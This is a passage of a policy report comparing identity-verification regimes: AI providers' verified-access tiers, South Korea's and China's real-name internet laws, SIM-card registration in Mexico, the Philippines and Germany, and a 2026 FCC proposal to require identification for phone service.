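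OpenAI's rules are stricter for people who work alone. A researcher can pass the ID check, buy the hardware key and get Blue approval, and still get standard refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, because that model requires Red approval, which is limited to organisations. OpenAI applies this limit even though it has already verified the researcher's identity. Organisations do offer extra safeguards, such as administrators who can limit access to particular staff, but OpenAI is treating a skilled freelancer as a greater risk than a new employee of an approved company.

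People who think a company has wrongly refused or banned them have to ask the same company to reconsider. Anthropic's safeguards team reviews appeals against bans, and OpenAI offers appeals only in some cases. Neither company's help pages mention an independent reviewer. A data-protection regulator can examine how a company handles someone's passport, but that is a different complaint from being denied access to a model. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expected Anthropic to have trouble defending the fairness of its appeals to a large number of users. The companies' help pages on verification give no totals for accounts verified, refused or banned, or for decisions reversed on appeal, so users cannot tell from them how often cases like the Taiwanese developer's occur.

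## Real-name internet rules in South Korea and China

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which customers to identify. South Korea and China have instead required websites and network companies to identify ordinary internet users, for long enough to produce some evidence of the effects. South Korea's main rule applied to people who posted on large websites from July 2007 until the Constitutional Court struck it down in August 2012. China has extended its rules several times, and since July 2025 it has had regulations for a national service that people can use to prove their identity to websites.

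### The Korean rule of 2007

South Korean politicians first required real names online because they worried about speech during elections. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a 2004 amendment to the election law made people submit their resident registration number, a national identification number, before posting on election-related sites. Pressure for a wider rule grew around 2005, when internet users exposed and abused several private people. In one case, strangers identified a young woman who had refused to clean up after her dog on the underground, and then asked about her relatives. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that supporters of the wider rule also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides.

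The wider rule took effect on 27 July 2007. To post a comment, users typically gave the site their name and resident registration number, which a credit-rating agency checked against its records. The site could then let them post under a nickname. It had to keep the verification record while the post was online and for six months afterwards. An operator that defied an order to introduce the checks could be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $30,000).

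At first the rule covered web portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. The trade magazine 설비건설 counted 16 portals, five sites for user-made content and 14 news sites, along with 1,150 public bodies. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every type of site, and the number of private sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it regarded them as private spaces.

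The lower threshold extended the rule to YouTube from 1 April 2009. Google, which owns YouTube, did not want to collect names that the government could later demand, so on 9 April it switched off uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site (Kim 2009, *Google Refuses to Bow to Gov’t Pressure*). Koreans could still post by selecting another country in their settings. A commission official said that without uploads and comments the Korean site might no longer fall under the rule.

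### Whether people behaved better

The commission found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9 per cent, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2012). Poynter does not say whether this means percentage points, or give the share of comments that were malicious before and after. If it does mean percentage points, a drop from 14 to 13.1 per cent of comments would be a small improvement, but a drop from 2 to 1.1 per cent would nearly halve the abuse. The Constitutional Court saw the commission's research and found no evidence in it of a significant fall.

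Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical analysis of online anonymity and user behaviors*, found a more favourable result. They collected about two million posts from 2005 to 2010 from the political forum of a large portal where people used nicknames. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, and compared the 60 days before the rule with the 60 days after it. They made the same comparison for 2006, when there was no rule, to allow for seasonal changes.

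| Share of posts on the portal's forum | Swear words, before | Swear words, after | Slanderous expressions, before | Slanderous expressions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (rule began in July) | 5.2% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| 2006 (no rule) | 6.0% | 6.7% | 29.2% | 33.5% |

The paper gives 22.7 per cent for slanderous expressions after the rule, but its own counts give about 27.7, so the first figure is probably a typing error. Even with that correction, both kinds of abuse fell in 2007, whereas they had risen over the same months of 2006. On a newspaper forum that already displayed people's real names, swearing rose only from 4.66 to 4.71 per cent of posts when the rule began. This supports the view that the rule, rather than a general change of mood, reduced abuse on the portal.

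It is less clear how the rule did this. Of 199 people who swore on the portal's forum in the month before the rule, 32 per cent swore again in the month after it. The equivalent figure for 2006 was 30 per cent. This measure leaves out how often each person swore, so it could miss regular users who swore less often after the rule. But the overall fall could also have come from a change in who was posting. Cho and colleagues also mention that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and existing members did not have to do anything new in July 2007. For those members, the main effect may have been that publicity about the law reminded them they could be identified.

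The rule may also have discouraged harmless posts. Average daily posts on the portal's forum fell from 462 in the three weeks before the rule began to 388 in the three weeks after, though the number of people posting hardly changed. Posting later rose well above its old level, and Cho and colleagues think political events affected posting more than the law did over that longer period. Woo, Na and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, found that people wrote less and deleted more after the rule began, but slander and swearing in posts did not fall. According to Cho and colleagues, that study used a small sample and covered only the ten days before and the ten days after the change.

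The Korean results are therefore consistent with a modest reduction in abuse at best. They also concern people insulting others from their own accounts, often on impulse. Someone planning a break-in or a fraud has much more reason to register with another person's name and number.

### The Nate and Cyworld breach

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular services in South Korea, which had about 50 million people at the time. The details included names, mobile numbers and email addresses, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea*, which called the theft the country's worst online security breach.

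Large Korean sites had commonly checked identities before the 2007 rule, so the breach does not show that the rule caused them to hold this data. But the rule made it harder for covered sites to stop collecting identity details or to delete them early. After further attacks on companies that stored such records, the commission said in December 2011 that it would review the system (The Korea Times, 2011). The government had not yet abolished it when the court ruled.

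### How the court reached its decision

Three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites challenged the rule, as did Media Today, an online news publisher. On 23 August 2012 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court of Korea found the rule unconstitutional in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*.

The judges rejected the claim that identity checks amounted to prior censorship, because officials did not read posts or decide which ones could appear. They instead treated the rule as a restriction on anonymous speech, press freedom and people's control over their personal data, and asked whether the restriction was excessive.

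The judges accepted that the government had a legitimate aim in preventing abuse, defamation and the spread of illegal material, and that identity checks were a suitable means. At this stage they asked only whether the rule could help, without examining whether it had. A person who knows that the police or a victim could find them may hesitate before posting, and a victim who wants to sue needs the poster's name.

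The rule failed when the judges considered less restrictive options. Investigators could often trace an author through an IP address. An offender could avoid this by using someone else's computer, but could also get past the identity check by using someone else's resident number. Sites could remove or temporarily block harmful posts, and courts could punish the author or award damages afterwards. The judges also noted that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without such a rule. They were somewhat optimistic about IP addresses, since many people can share one, but their point about borrowed identities applies to almost any check based on a name and number.

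The judges also thought the rule covered too much. Sites had to identify everyone who posted so that a few offenders could be caught, and a site might have to keep the record indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. The commission used estimates of visitor numbers to choose which sites to cover, and the judges doubted that anyone could count visitors accurately. Read literally, the law also required sites to identify people who only read posts, although the commission did not enforce it that way.

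Finally, the judges weighed the rule's benefits against its harms. They said that a restriction on speech before publication needs clear proof of a public benefit, which the commission's own research did not provide. Users could move to foreign sites or to social networks that the rule exempted. The judges did not say how many had done so, and an official at the Korean portal Daum had told The Korea Times (2009) that not many users went abroad. The harms they cited were that some people would keep quiet for fear of punishment, that there was a risk of leaks, and that foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no resident number could not post at all.

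### The Korean identity rules that survived

Identity checks continued in South Korea after the ruling. On the day of the ruling, the court also dismissed a challenge to a law that let investigators ask telecommunications and internet companies for users' personal details, according to *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012) by PSPD, a Korean civil-rights group. PSPD urged portals to stop handing over such details. People still had to identify themselves to get a mobile phone number.

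Until January 2021, a separate rule for election periods required news sites to verify the names of people who posted for or against a party or candidate. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court found that this rule also violated the right to anonymous speech.

The requirement for public bodies' message boards is still in force. The Constitutional Court upheld it by five votes to four on 22 December 2022, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. In *정보통신망 이용촉진 및 정보보호 등에 관한 법률 제44조의5 제1항 제1호 위헌확인* (2022), the majority reasoned that people on these boards mostly discuss public matters and so have a greater responsibility to the community. This reasoning is debatable, since someone criticising a government office on its own website has a particular reason to stay anonymous.

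The wider rule also kept its public support. In 2019 the commission's chair said he would back a bill to restore compulsory identification, ETNews reported. In a November 2020 poll of 1,000 adults, 80 per cent favoured a real-name system to prevent malicious comments and 9 per cent opposed one (Shin, 2021, *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system*).

### China's real-name law

China's identity requirements cover much more than posting online. City governments began introducing them in 2009, and the national legislature adopted a general requirement in 2012. The main requirement is now in the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026.

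Article 26 (previously Article 24) applies to companies that provide internet connections, landlines, mobile phones, domain names, messaging or services for publishing information. They must require each user's true identity and refuse service to anyone who does not give it. The rule applies to companies of any size, from small forums to the country's largest social network. A company that will not correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000), and officials can close its website. Companies must also keep network logs for at least six months and help the police and security agencies with investigations.

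Most websites have met this duty by asking for a mobile number, since the phone company has already checked the subscriber's identity card (The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*). The China Media Project reports that some sites also ask for the identity card number, and that Huawei's cloud software requires a face scan as well.

### How the network number and certificate work

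China's national online identity service lets people prove their identity without giving their personal details to each website. The Ministry of Public Security's regulations, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025, define the service's two parts. A network number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but does not contain their name or identity card number in readable form. A network certificate is the digital credential that carries the number.

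Suppose a woman in Chengdu wants to join a forum. She installs the ministry's app, scans her identity card and face, and receives a number and certificate. If she chooses to verify herself with the certificate, the forum asks the state platform to check it. The platform may return only the result if the forum does not need to keep her identity details. The forum is then not allowed to ask for her name or card number unless another law requires it or she agrees. She can also use the certificate on a shopping app, although the shop will still need an address to deliver her order.

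Use of the service is voluntary. The regulations require websites to treat people who verify themselves in other ways the same as those who use the service, and they require government departments and major industries to keep other methods available.

### What the state can see

Checking a certificate reveals its holder to the state platform, and would normally also reveal which website requested the check and when. A record of these checks could show that the woman joined the forum on Tuesday evening, but not what she wrote there. The regulations do not specify how long the platform keeps such records. They forbid the platform to use identity data for other purposes without the person's separate consent, except where other laws allow it. The platform may also withhold information about how it uses someone's data where a law requires secrecy.

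Before this service existed, Chinese police could identify a forum user by asking the forum for a phone number and then asking the phone company for the subscriber's name. With the national service, an investigator could instead go to a single platform under the police ministry, which might also be able to list the other websites where the person had used the certificate. *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), by the human-rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19, argues that users give the government access to their "entire digital trail". That overstates what a record of identity checks contains, but the police can demand users' posts from the websites.

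The government presents the service as protection against companies that collect too much personal data and lose it. In Yangcheng Evening News's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), Zheng Fang, an AI professor at Tsinghua University, explains that each verification works only once, so a thief who copies one cannot reuse it. Officials describe the service as "real name without showing the name". A forum cannot leak an identity card number it never receives, and leaks are a real problem. In 2020 hackers obtained the details of more than 500 million people through the social network Weibo.

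Critics reply that the service moves the risk to the state. The China Media Project points out that hackers broke into the Shanghai police database in 2022. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, argued that a new system could do little to protect people who had already given their details to hundreds of apps. She said its real purpose was to control behaviour online. Weibo suspended her account after she criticised the plan.

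CHRD and ARTICLE 19 also warn that officials could silence someone on every participating website by cancelling a single certificate. At present, that person could still verify with a phone number, because the regulations preserve other methods, but the danger would grow if websites dropped them. A system that hides a user's name only from websites therefore gives much less protection than one that hides it from everyone.

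In July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (2026) reported that 40 million people had enrolled in the national online identity service, up from 6 million in May 2025. They had used it 280 million times, or about seven times each, on more than 530 apps and websites. Fewer than 4 per cent of China's 1.1 billion internet users have enrolled, so the critics' prediction that enrolment would become unavoidable has not yet come true. But 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention the service, and some encourage organisations to prefer it.

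### Evidence on fraud and cybercrime in China

There is little evidence that China's rules have reduced cybercrime. Li (2026) reported in *今年以来累计侦办网络违法犯罪案件3.6万余起* that Chinese police handled more than 36,000 online offences in 2026 up to mid-September. Like the number of reported incidents in India, that total cannot show whether the rules prevented any crimes. It also does not show how many offenders the police found through identity records.

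The ministry acknowledges that some accounts registered under a real name are used by somebody else. It says websites now use the national service to address this, but it has not published a count of such accounts. A face check at sign-up would stop a criminal from registering with a stolen card number, but the cardholder could still sell the account afterwards.

Two studies of the 2017 law measured its effect on behaviour. Li and Hui, in *The Impact of Anonymity*, examined 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums and found that real-name registration reduced piracy only briefly and increased it in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment sites that introduced checks at different times, and found that information quality improved on the site that had introduced them. Neither study measured fraud or hacking.

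Officials also claim narrower successes for the national service. According to Legal Daily's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026), it has curbed ticket touts at the National Museum and made it harder to use a stand-in for a public exam. The newspaper gives no before-and-after figures, but an identity check can plausibly work in these cases because the museum or exam hall can compare the visitor with the booking.

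The newspaper also describes a trial in which airline passengers book with a network certificate instead of typing in their details. Fraudsters use leaked bookings to contact passengers about fake flight changes and refunds, which would be harder if fewer companies held passengers' names and numbers. Any reduction in this fraud would come from airlines and ticket agents holding less personal data, rather than from police being able to identify more people.

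## Compulsory registration of SIM cards

Compulsory registration of SIM cards, the cards or built-in chips that identify a subscriber to a mobile network, is the most widespread identity rule for network access. It mainly affects prepaid customers, who could otherwise buy a SIM with cash and stay anonymous. Customers on monthly contracts usually give their names anyway for billing. Registration also lets most Chinese websites satisfy the country's real-name rule by asking for a mobile number, because the phone company has already checked the subscriber's identity card.

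Around 90 countries had laws requiring SIM card registration in 2016, according to *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*, a statement by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020* (2020) reported 155 by January 2020, and the consumer research site Comparitech now counts more than 160. Europe is more divided. Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) found a requirement in 19 of the 28 countries it studied, with proposals pending in Latvia and Malta. The United States has no such law, although its government is considering an identification rule for phone service.

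### At the counter

In the simplest systems, a shopkeeper copies the customer's name and document number into an app, and the phone company stores them and switches on the SIM. If nobody checks the details against official records, an invented number may pass. Stricter systems check whether the name and number match in a national identity database. Someone with a stolen identity card could still pass, so some governments also require a fingerprint or face scan, which software compares with the one on file for that identity number.

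Just over 35 countries require biometrics to register a SIM card, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* Bangladesh, Jordan and Saudi Arabia take fingerprints, while Nigeria, Singapore and China use face recognition, sometimes together with fingerprints. The phone company needs only a yes or no from the database to verify a customer, and keeping its own copy of the fingerprint gives thieves another place to steal it from.

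Sellers can defeat even a good biometric check. A dealer who earns a commission on each SIM can scan a customer's finger twice, register a second card in the customer's name and sell it to someone else. India had required identification for years when its telecommunications minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in August 2023 that the government had disconnected 5.2 million fraudulently obtained lines and blacklisted 67,000 SIM dealers. Those figures cover only the fraud that officials detected.

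### Mexico's first two registries

Mexico has tried compulsory registration three times. The government decreed the first registry, RENAUT, on 9 February 2009 and put the interior ministry in charge of the data, according to Portal Político's *Con éxito el registro de datos de celulares*. People had until 10 April 2010 to register by text message. The legal scholar Dante Haro Reyes pointed out in Universidad de Guadalajara's *Difícil frenar la delincuencia con el registro de celulares* that they could give false details when doing so.

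The government abandoned RENAUT in 2011. The Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma writes that people's data had been on sale and that criminals had used it for extortion and kidnapping, two of the crimes the registry was supposed to reduce.

According to the Mexican digital-rights group R3D, which campaigned against RENAUT's successors, extortion rose by 40 per cent and kidnapping by 8 per cent while the registry operated. These figures do not show that the registry caused the increases, because violence linked to drug trafficking was growing at the time and the registry covered the whole country, leaving no unregistered region for comparison. They do make it unlikely that the registry greatly reduced crime. However, RENAUT accepted invented names, so its results are weak evidence of what a registry with accurate records could do.

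Mexico's Congress created a second registry, PANAUT, in April 2021. It would have required phone users to give their name, nationality, identity number and biometric data to a database run by the telecommunications regulator. The Supreme Court struck down the whole scheme in April 2022. The majority was nine votes, according to Justice Ríos Farjat's separate opinion, *Voto particular en la acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021*.

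The court's main reason, according to a press release (SCJN 2022), was that other measures would serve public safety equally well and do less harm to privacy. The full judgment, SCJN's *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y acumulada*, describes these alternatives. Phone companies already had to keep, for two years, subscribers' names and addresses, the numbers they called, the times of the calls and the phones' locations. Prosecutors generally needed a judge's order to see these records, and they could also ask a judge to let them intercept a suspect's calls for up to six months. PANAUT, by contrast, would have collected biometric data from everyone and passed it to investigators without a judge's approval, and the law set no date for deleting it.

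The judges also doubted that PANAUT would identify more offenders. They wrote that past experience suggested that criminals were unlikely to use phones registered in their own names, and that a leak could make some crimes easier to commit.

### The registration that began in 2026

Mexico began a new registration scheme on 9 January 2026. Every mobile line must now be registered to an identified person or company, and individuals must show an official document with their population registry number, the CURP. Phone companies hold the data instead of the government, according to El Cronista's *Evita que el gobierno bloquee tu línea telefónica*. This avoids a central database like PANAUT, which the court rejected. The scheme also resembles the existing phone-company records that the court considered less harmful, though the judges said they were not deciding whether those records were constitutional.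 When social media posts claimed that the court had struck down the new scheme, El Cronista's *Adiós registro de usuarios de telefonía móvil* explained that the ruling concerned only PANAUT.

According to the law firm CCN's note *Vinculación y registro de líneas telefónicas móviles* (2026), the phone company records, for a business line, the business's name, tax number and phone number, the source it consulted, and the result of an identity check on the business's legal representative. An investigator who traces a call to that line learns which business holds it, but has to ask the business which employee had the phone.

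Telcel, Mexico's largest operator, acknowledged a vulnerability in its registration platform in the first days of registration, according to Energy21's *Telcel admite vulnerabilidad en registro telefónico*. *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that customers complained in June that operators had registered their lines without asking, which the regulator had allowed for contract customers. That month, the regulator also told people to look for unfamiliar numbers under their CURP and cancel them, according to El Imparcial's *¿Detectaste números desconocidos en tu CURP?* (2026). People who don't check could come under suspicion for calls a stranger made from a number registered to them.

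Mexico's original deadline for registering mobile lines was 30 June. Telecompaper's *Mexico's CRT confirms extension of mobile line registration deadline* reported that more than half of all numbers were still unregistered days before the deadline, so the regulator set later deadlines based on each number's last digit. At the first cutoff in August, it suspended about 2.5 million lines and expected to restore a similar number within days, according to El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026). Suspended lines can still make emergency calls and receive earthquake alerts.

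People in Mexico had registered 107.8 million mobile lines by 5 December, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). That is 91 per cent of the 119 million lines that the regulator expects people to register (Cuarto Poder, *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre*, 2026), but only 75 per cent of the 144 million that it says exist (Pulso San Luis, *Suman más de 100 millones de líneas registradas*, 2026). The difference of 25 million matches the number of disused lines that the regulator planned to clear out (El Imparcial, *¿Cuánto cuesta recuperar mi línea telefónica si no la registré con CURP?*, 2026). The consultancy CIU counted 157.1 million active lines in June, which would put the share at 69 per cent.

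El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026) attributes the loss of 7.6 million lines in the first nine months of the year to registration. However, the total had fallen by 4.9 million by the end of June, before the August suspensions, according to Telecompaper's *Mexico deactivates 1.7 million mobile lines in Q2* (2026). Many of the missing lines were probably spare SIMs that nobody bothered to register. Smaller operators gained customers over the year, and the total number of active lines in September was only 2.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to El Imparcial's *Telcel, Movistar y AT&T perdieron 7.6 millones de líneas* (2026).

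None of these figures measures crime. President Claudia Sheinbaum defended the suspensions by saying that more than 80 per cent of extortion threats come by phone, according to El Sur Acapulco's *Defienden suspensión de líneas; 80% de extorsiones son telefónicas* (2026). That is a reason to focus on phones, but it does not show how many extortionists used anonymous lines, or how many would stop if they had to register under someone else's name. It is also too early to judge the result, and even a clear fall in extortion during 2026 could have another cause, because a national law against extortion took effect only weeks before registration began.

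### Mass disconnection in the Philippines

The Philippines has gone further than Mexico. It passed its registration law in October 2022 after a wave of scam text messages, and required a selfie as well as an identity document. By the final deadline in July 2023, people had registered about 114 million of some 168 million SIMs. Phone companies then deactivated the other 54 million.

Many of those cards were probably spare or abandoned, so the number cut off does not measure how many scammers lost a line. Metro Manila police recorded more than twice as many cybercrimes in the first half of 2023 as a year earlier. This increase does not prove that registration failed, because the period ended before the mass deactivation and victims may have become more willing to report.

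The stronger evidence against compulsory registration is that the records are unreliable. In September 2023 the Philippine National Bureau of Investigation told senators that its staff had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey. Police raiding scam centres have also found thousands of SIMs registered to other people. A scammer with many such cards can discard each one after a few messages, and an investigator who traces a card will find someone else's details or a fake identity.

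### What is known about the effect on crime

No published study with a control group appears to have tested whether SIM registration reduces crime. GSMA said in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence of a direct link between the two, and its later page *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* calls the link "perceived but unproven". GSMA's members have a reason to be sceptical, because they pay for registration and lose customers to it, but governments have not produced a convincing study in reply. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, the European Commission asked member states for evidence of benefits in 2012 and concluded that registration had none for criminal investigations.

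Europe would be a good place for a proper study. Researchers could compare the change in phone fraud after a country introduced registration with the trend over the same years in countries without it. Latvia or Malta would provide a new case if it adopts its proposal. But a SIM bought in one European country works in the others, so a fraudster in a country with registration can buy an anonymous card across the border. That would make the law less effective and the comparison harder to interpret.

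Even a careful study of crime rates could miss a real benefit of registration, because it might help detectives solve a few hundred serious cases a year without changing the national totals. Measuring this benefit would require police records of the kind missing for India's cloud and VPN rule, and a judgement on whether police could have found each suspect another way.

### The German law before the European court

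Two brothers, Patrick and Jonas Breyer, challenged the German registration law in a case that ended at the European Court of Human Rights. Since 2004 German phone companies have had to collect details including the name, address, date of birth and phone number of every customer, even prepaid customers whose names they do not need for billing. Companies had to delete these details at the end of the year after the contract ended.

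On 30 January 2020, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), by six votes to one, that Germany's SIM registration law did not violate the right to private life (press release, *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards*, 2020). The judgment became final that September.

The majority considered the interference with privacy limited because companies stored only basic details, and no record of whom a customer had called or where. Only certain authorities could request the details, for defined tasks, and regulators could review how they used that power. Inimõiguste giid's *Breyer vs. Saksamaa* explains that European countries also had no common approach to prepaid cards, so each had some freedom to choose its own. The majority accepted that registration made investigations simpler and faster. It acknowledged that criminals could use false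 names or foreign cards, but did not think this made the law useless. The judges were applying a legal standard, which did not require crime statistics.

Judge Carlo Ranzoni dissented. According to a summary by the digital-rights network EDRi, he objected that the law covered every SIM customer and was not limited to terrorism or other serious crime. He also thought the majority had underestimated what a name can reveal. A name and address are not sensitive on their own, but they let the authorities attribute every call or message on a phone number to a person. In an earlier case, Benedik v. Slovenia, the court had treated linking an internet address to a subscriber as more serious.

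A legal commentary by Strasbourg Observers (2020) agrees with the majority that the data were limited in nature but finds merit in Ranzoni's criticism of the safeguards. This position is reasonable because the seriousness of a request depends on what investigators already have. A subscriber's name identifies the sender if they have a threatening message, but names turn a list of phones near a demonstration into a list of protesters. A judge reviewing requests could distinguish these cases, but German law did not generally require judicial approval for access to subscriber details.

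The ruling gives little support to the stricter systems elsewhere. The German law required no fingerprints or face scans and limited how long companies kept the data, while PANAUT would have collected biometrics with no deletion date.

### The UN report on anonymity

Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, took a much stricter view than the European court. David Kaye, then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression, argued that anonymity and encryption deserve strong protection because they allow people to form opinions and share information without fear of punishment. In his view, governments may restrict them only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as public safety, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

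Kaye concluded that blanket prohibitions fail that test. He recommended that states not require SIM registration or make "the identification of users a condition for access to digital communications", as quoted in the Internet Society's *Strong Support From The UN Special Rapporteur David Kaye For Anonymity* (2015). He was concerned that registration could let governments monitor journalists and other individuals far beyond any legitimate need.

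Fundación Karisma gives an example of that danger from Ukraine, where people at a 2014 protest received a text message telling them they had been registered as participants. The sender needed to know only which phones were nearby. With a registration database, the authorities could also have learned the owners' names.

Kaye's recommendations do not bind governments, but the European court's judgment binds Germany. The two also dealt with different rights. The Breyers had complained about freedom of expression and privacy, but the court considered only privacy and did not decide whether people have a right to communicate anonymously. South Korea's Constitutional Court did consider anonymous speech, and demanded clear proof of a public benefit. If judges applied that standard to SIM registration, governments would struggle to meet it with the crime evidence they have published so far.

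## The 2026 US proposal to require identification for phone service

No US federal law requires people to show identification when they buy a prepaid phone. On 30 April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, voted 3–0 to consider requiring it, according to Mondaq's *FCC proposes stronger know your customer rules*. The main aim is to reduce robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice and are often scams. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC 26-27, 2026) sets out the plan, using the checks banks run on their customers as a model.

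Phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers. Under a 2020 rule, the company where a call starts must take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, but it can choose its own methods. The FCC now believes some companies do too little, and it is considering requiring them to collect specific information from customers.

### What customers would have to provide

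A provider would need a new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and another phone number before connecting them. Banks collect the first three and a date of birth, which the FCC is also considering whether to require. The provider might have to check the details against supporting records, such as a copy of an identity document.

High-volume callers would also have to state what they wanted the service for, such as marketing or a political campaign, and give the IP address they would place each call from. They might have to supply incorporation records, a state certificate of good standing, independent evidence of their address, and signs of a real business such as a shop or website. The FCC has not defined "high-volume" but suggests it could mean more calls than a person would make from a personal account.

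Providers would keep this information for four years after the customer left. That matches the time limit for penalising deliberate illegal robocalls and spoofing (faking the number shown on the recipient's screen).

### Questions and one draft rule

The penalty is the only part of the proposal that the FCC has drafted as a rule. It would add a base fine of $2,500 per call to a table of fines, and phone companies, not callers, would pay it. If a company failed to check a customer who then made 10,000 illegal calls, the base penalty would be $25 million. The FCC rejected a single fine per customer because it would be the same for ten illegal calls as for ten million.

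The FCC asks for comments on everything else, including whether prepaid customers should face different rules, whether a P.O. box should count as an address, and whether companies that follow official guidance should be safe from punishment. It also asks what "renewing" means, which matters for prepaid phones because many customers pay month by month. If each payment counted as a renewal, people with anonymous phones would have to identify themselves within weeks of the rule taking effect; otherwise, they could keep those phones for years.

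The FCC might not have to publish draft wording before adopting an identification rule. US law lets an agency describe the subjects and issues involved instead, but a court can strike down a final rule that the public could not reasonably have foreseen.

### The FCC's case

The FCC expects identity checks to keep some scammers off the network and to help investigators find the others. It receives more complaints about illegal calls than about anything else, and cites an estimate that phone scams cost victims $850 million a year. Banking groups support the proposal and cite a figure of nearly $200 billion, according to *A new FCC proposal could spell the end of the burner phone* (Gioino, 2026). That figure covers fraud and scam losses in general, so it does not show how much identity checks could save.

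The FCC also says that accurate customer records would help police investigate drug deals, human trafficking or espionage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, regards this as the real purpose of the proposal, which it calls a move to abolish anonymous phones. The FCC is open about wanting the records for these investigations, and a name might well help more in a case about one phone than in a case about millions of automated calls. But the FCC gives no figures on how often investigators fail because a phone has no name attached.

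The notice mentions AI only as a tool that phone companies might use to check customers, and does not discuss AI-generated calls. The FCC asks whether to protect companies that use an effective AI tool from penalties. Yet the notice's list of checks for high-volume callers closely follows a 2024 settlement with Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

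### People without documents or a safe address

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), two more digital-rights groups, oppose checking every customer. Their *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) cites research showing that more than 7 million voting-age citizens have no current government photo ID. Citizens of color are almost four times as likely as white citizens to lack one. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected separately. Their *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2.6 million adult citizens with no government photo ID of any kind. Neither figure includes non-citizens.

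The FCC has left open whether customers would have to show photo ID, and the number of these people who would lose phone service depends on that. It proposes collecting an identification number, which need not come from a photo card. Banks accept a taxpayer number from Americans, which for most people is their Social Security number. If phone companies could also accept that number and check it against a database, most of the 7 million could still get phone service, but they could not if photo ID were required.

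The other requirements would exclude some people who do have an identification number. Someone who sleeps in a shelter may have no permanent address, and a first-time phone buyer may have no alternate number, since 78 per cent of Americans live in homes with only mobile phones.

The FCC is considering rejecting P.O. boxes and mail-forwarding addresses because scammers use them to hide, but people escaping violent partners also use them to hide. The National Network to End Domestic Violence, which CDT and EPIC quote, told the FCC that for survivors "access to a phone is often access to safety itself". Many states give survivors a substitute address so they don't have to reveal where they live. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau lets banks accept the address of the agency running the state program, and the FCC could do the same for phone companies. That would protect the survivor's location,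 but the company would still have a record connecting the survivor's name to the new number.

Carriers must connect emergency calls even from a phone with no active plan, so she could still reach the police. But a shelter, lawyer or employer would have no number to call her back on.

### What carriers have already lost

Large US carriers have repeatedly failed to protect customer data. CDT and EPIC cite a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that affected about 77 million people and exposed Social Security and driving-licence numbers. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that thieves had taken call and text records for about 110 million customers from a cloud service that required only a username and password. The four biggest carriers had also sold customers' location data without consent, and some of it reached bounty hunters.

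Another AT&T leak, disclosed in 2024, is a strong argument against keeping identity records for four years after customers leave. EFF and ACLU report that it exposed the data of 7.6 million current account holders and more than 65 million former ones. About nine in ten of those affected were former customers, so the leak would have been far smaller if AT&T had deleted their details when they left.

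Carriers already collect identity details from many contract customers for credit checks, so the proposal would add little new data about them. The extra risk would fall mainly on prepaid customers and on customers of smaller companies. The FCC counts more than 4,000 small wired carriers and nearly 500 small wireless ones, and many may have weaker security than AT&T.

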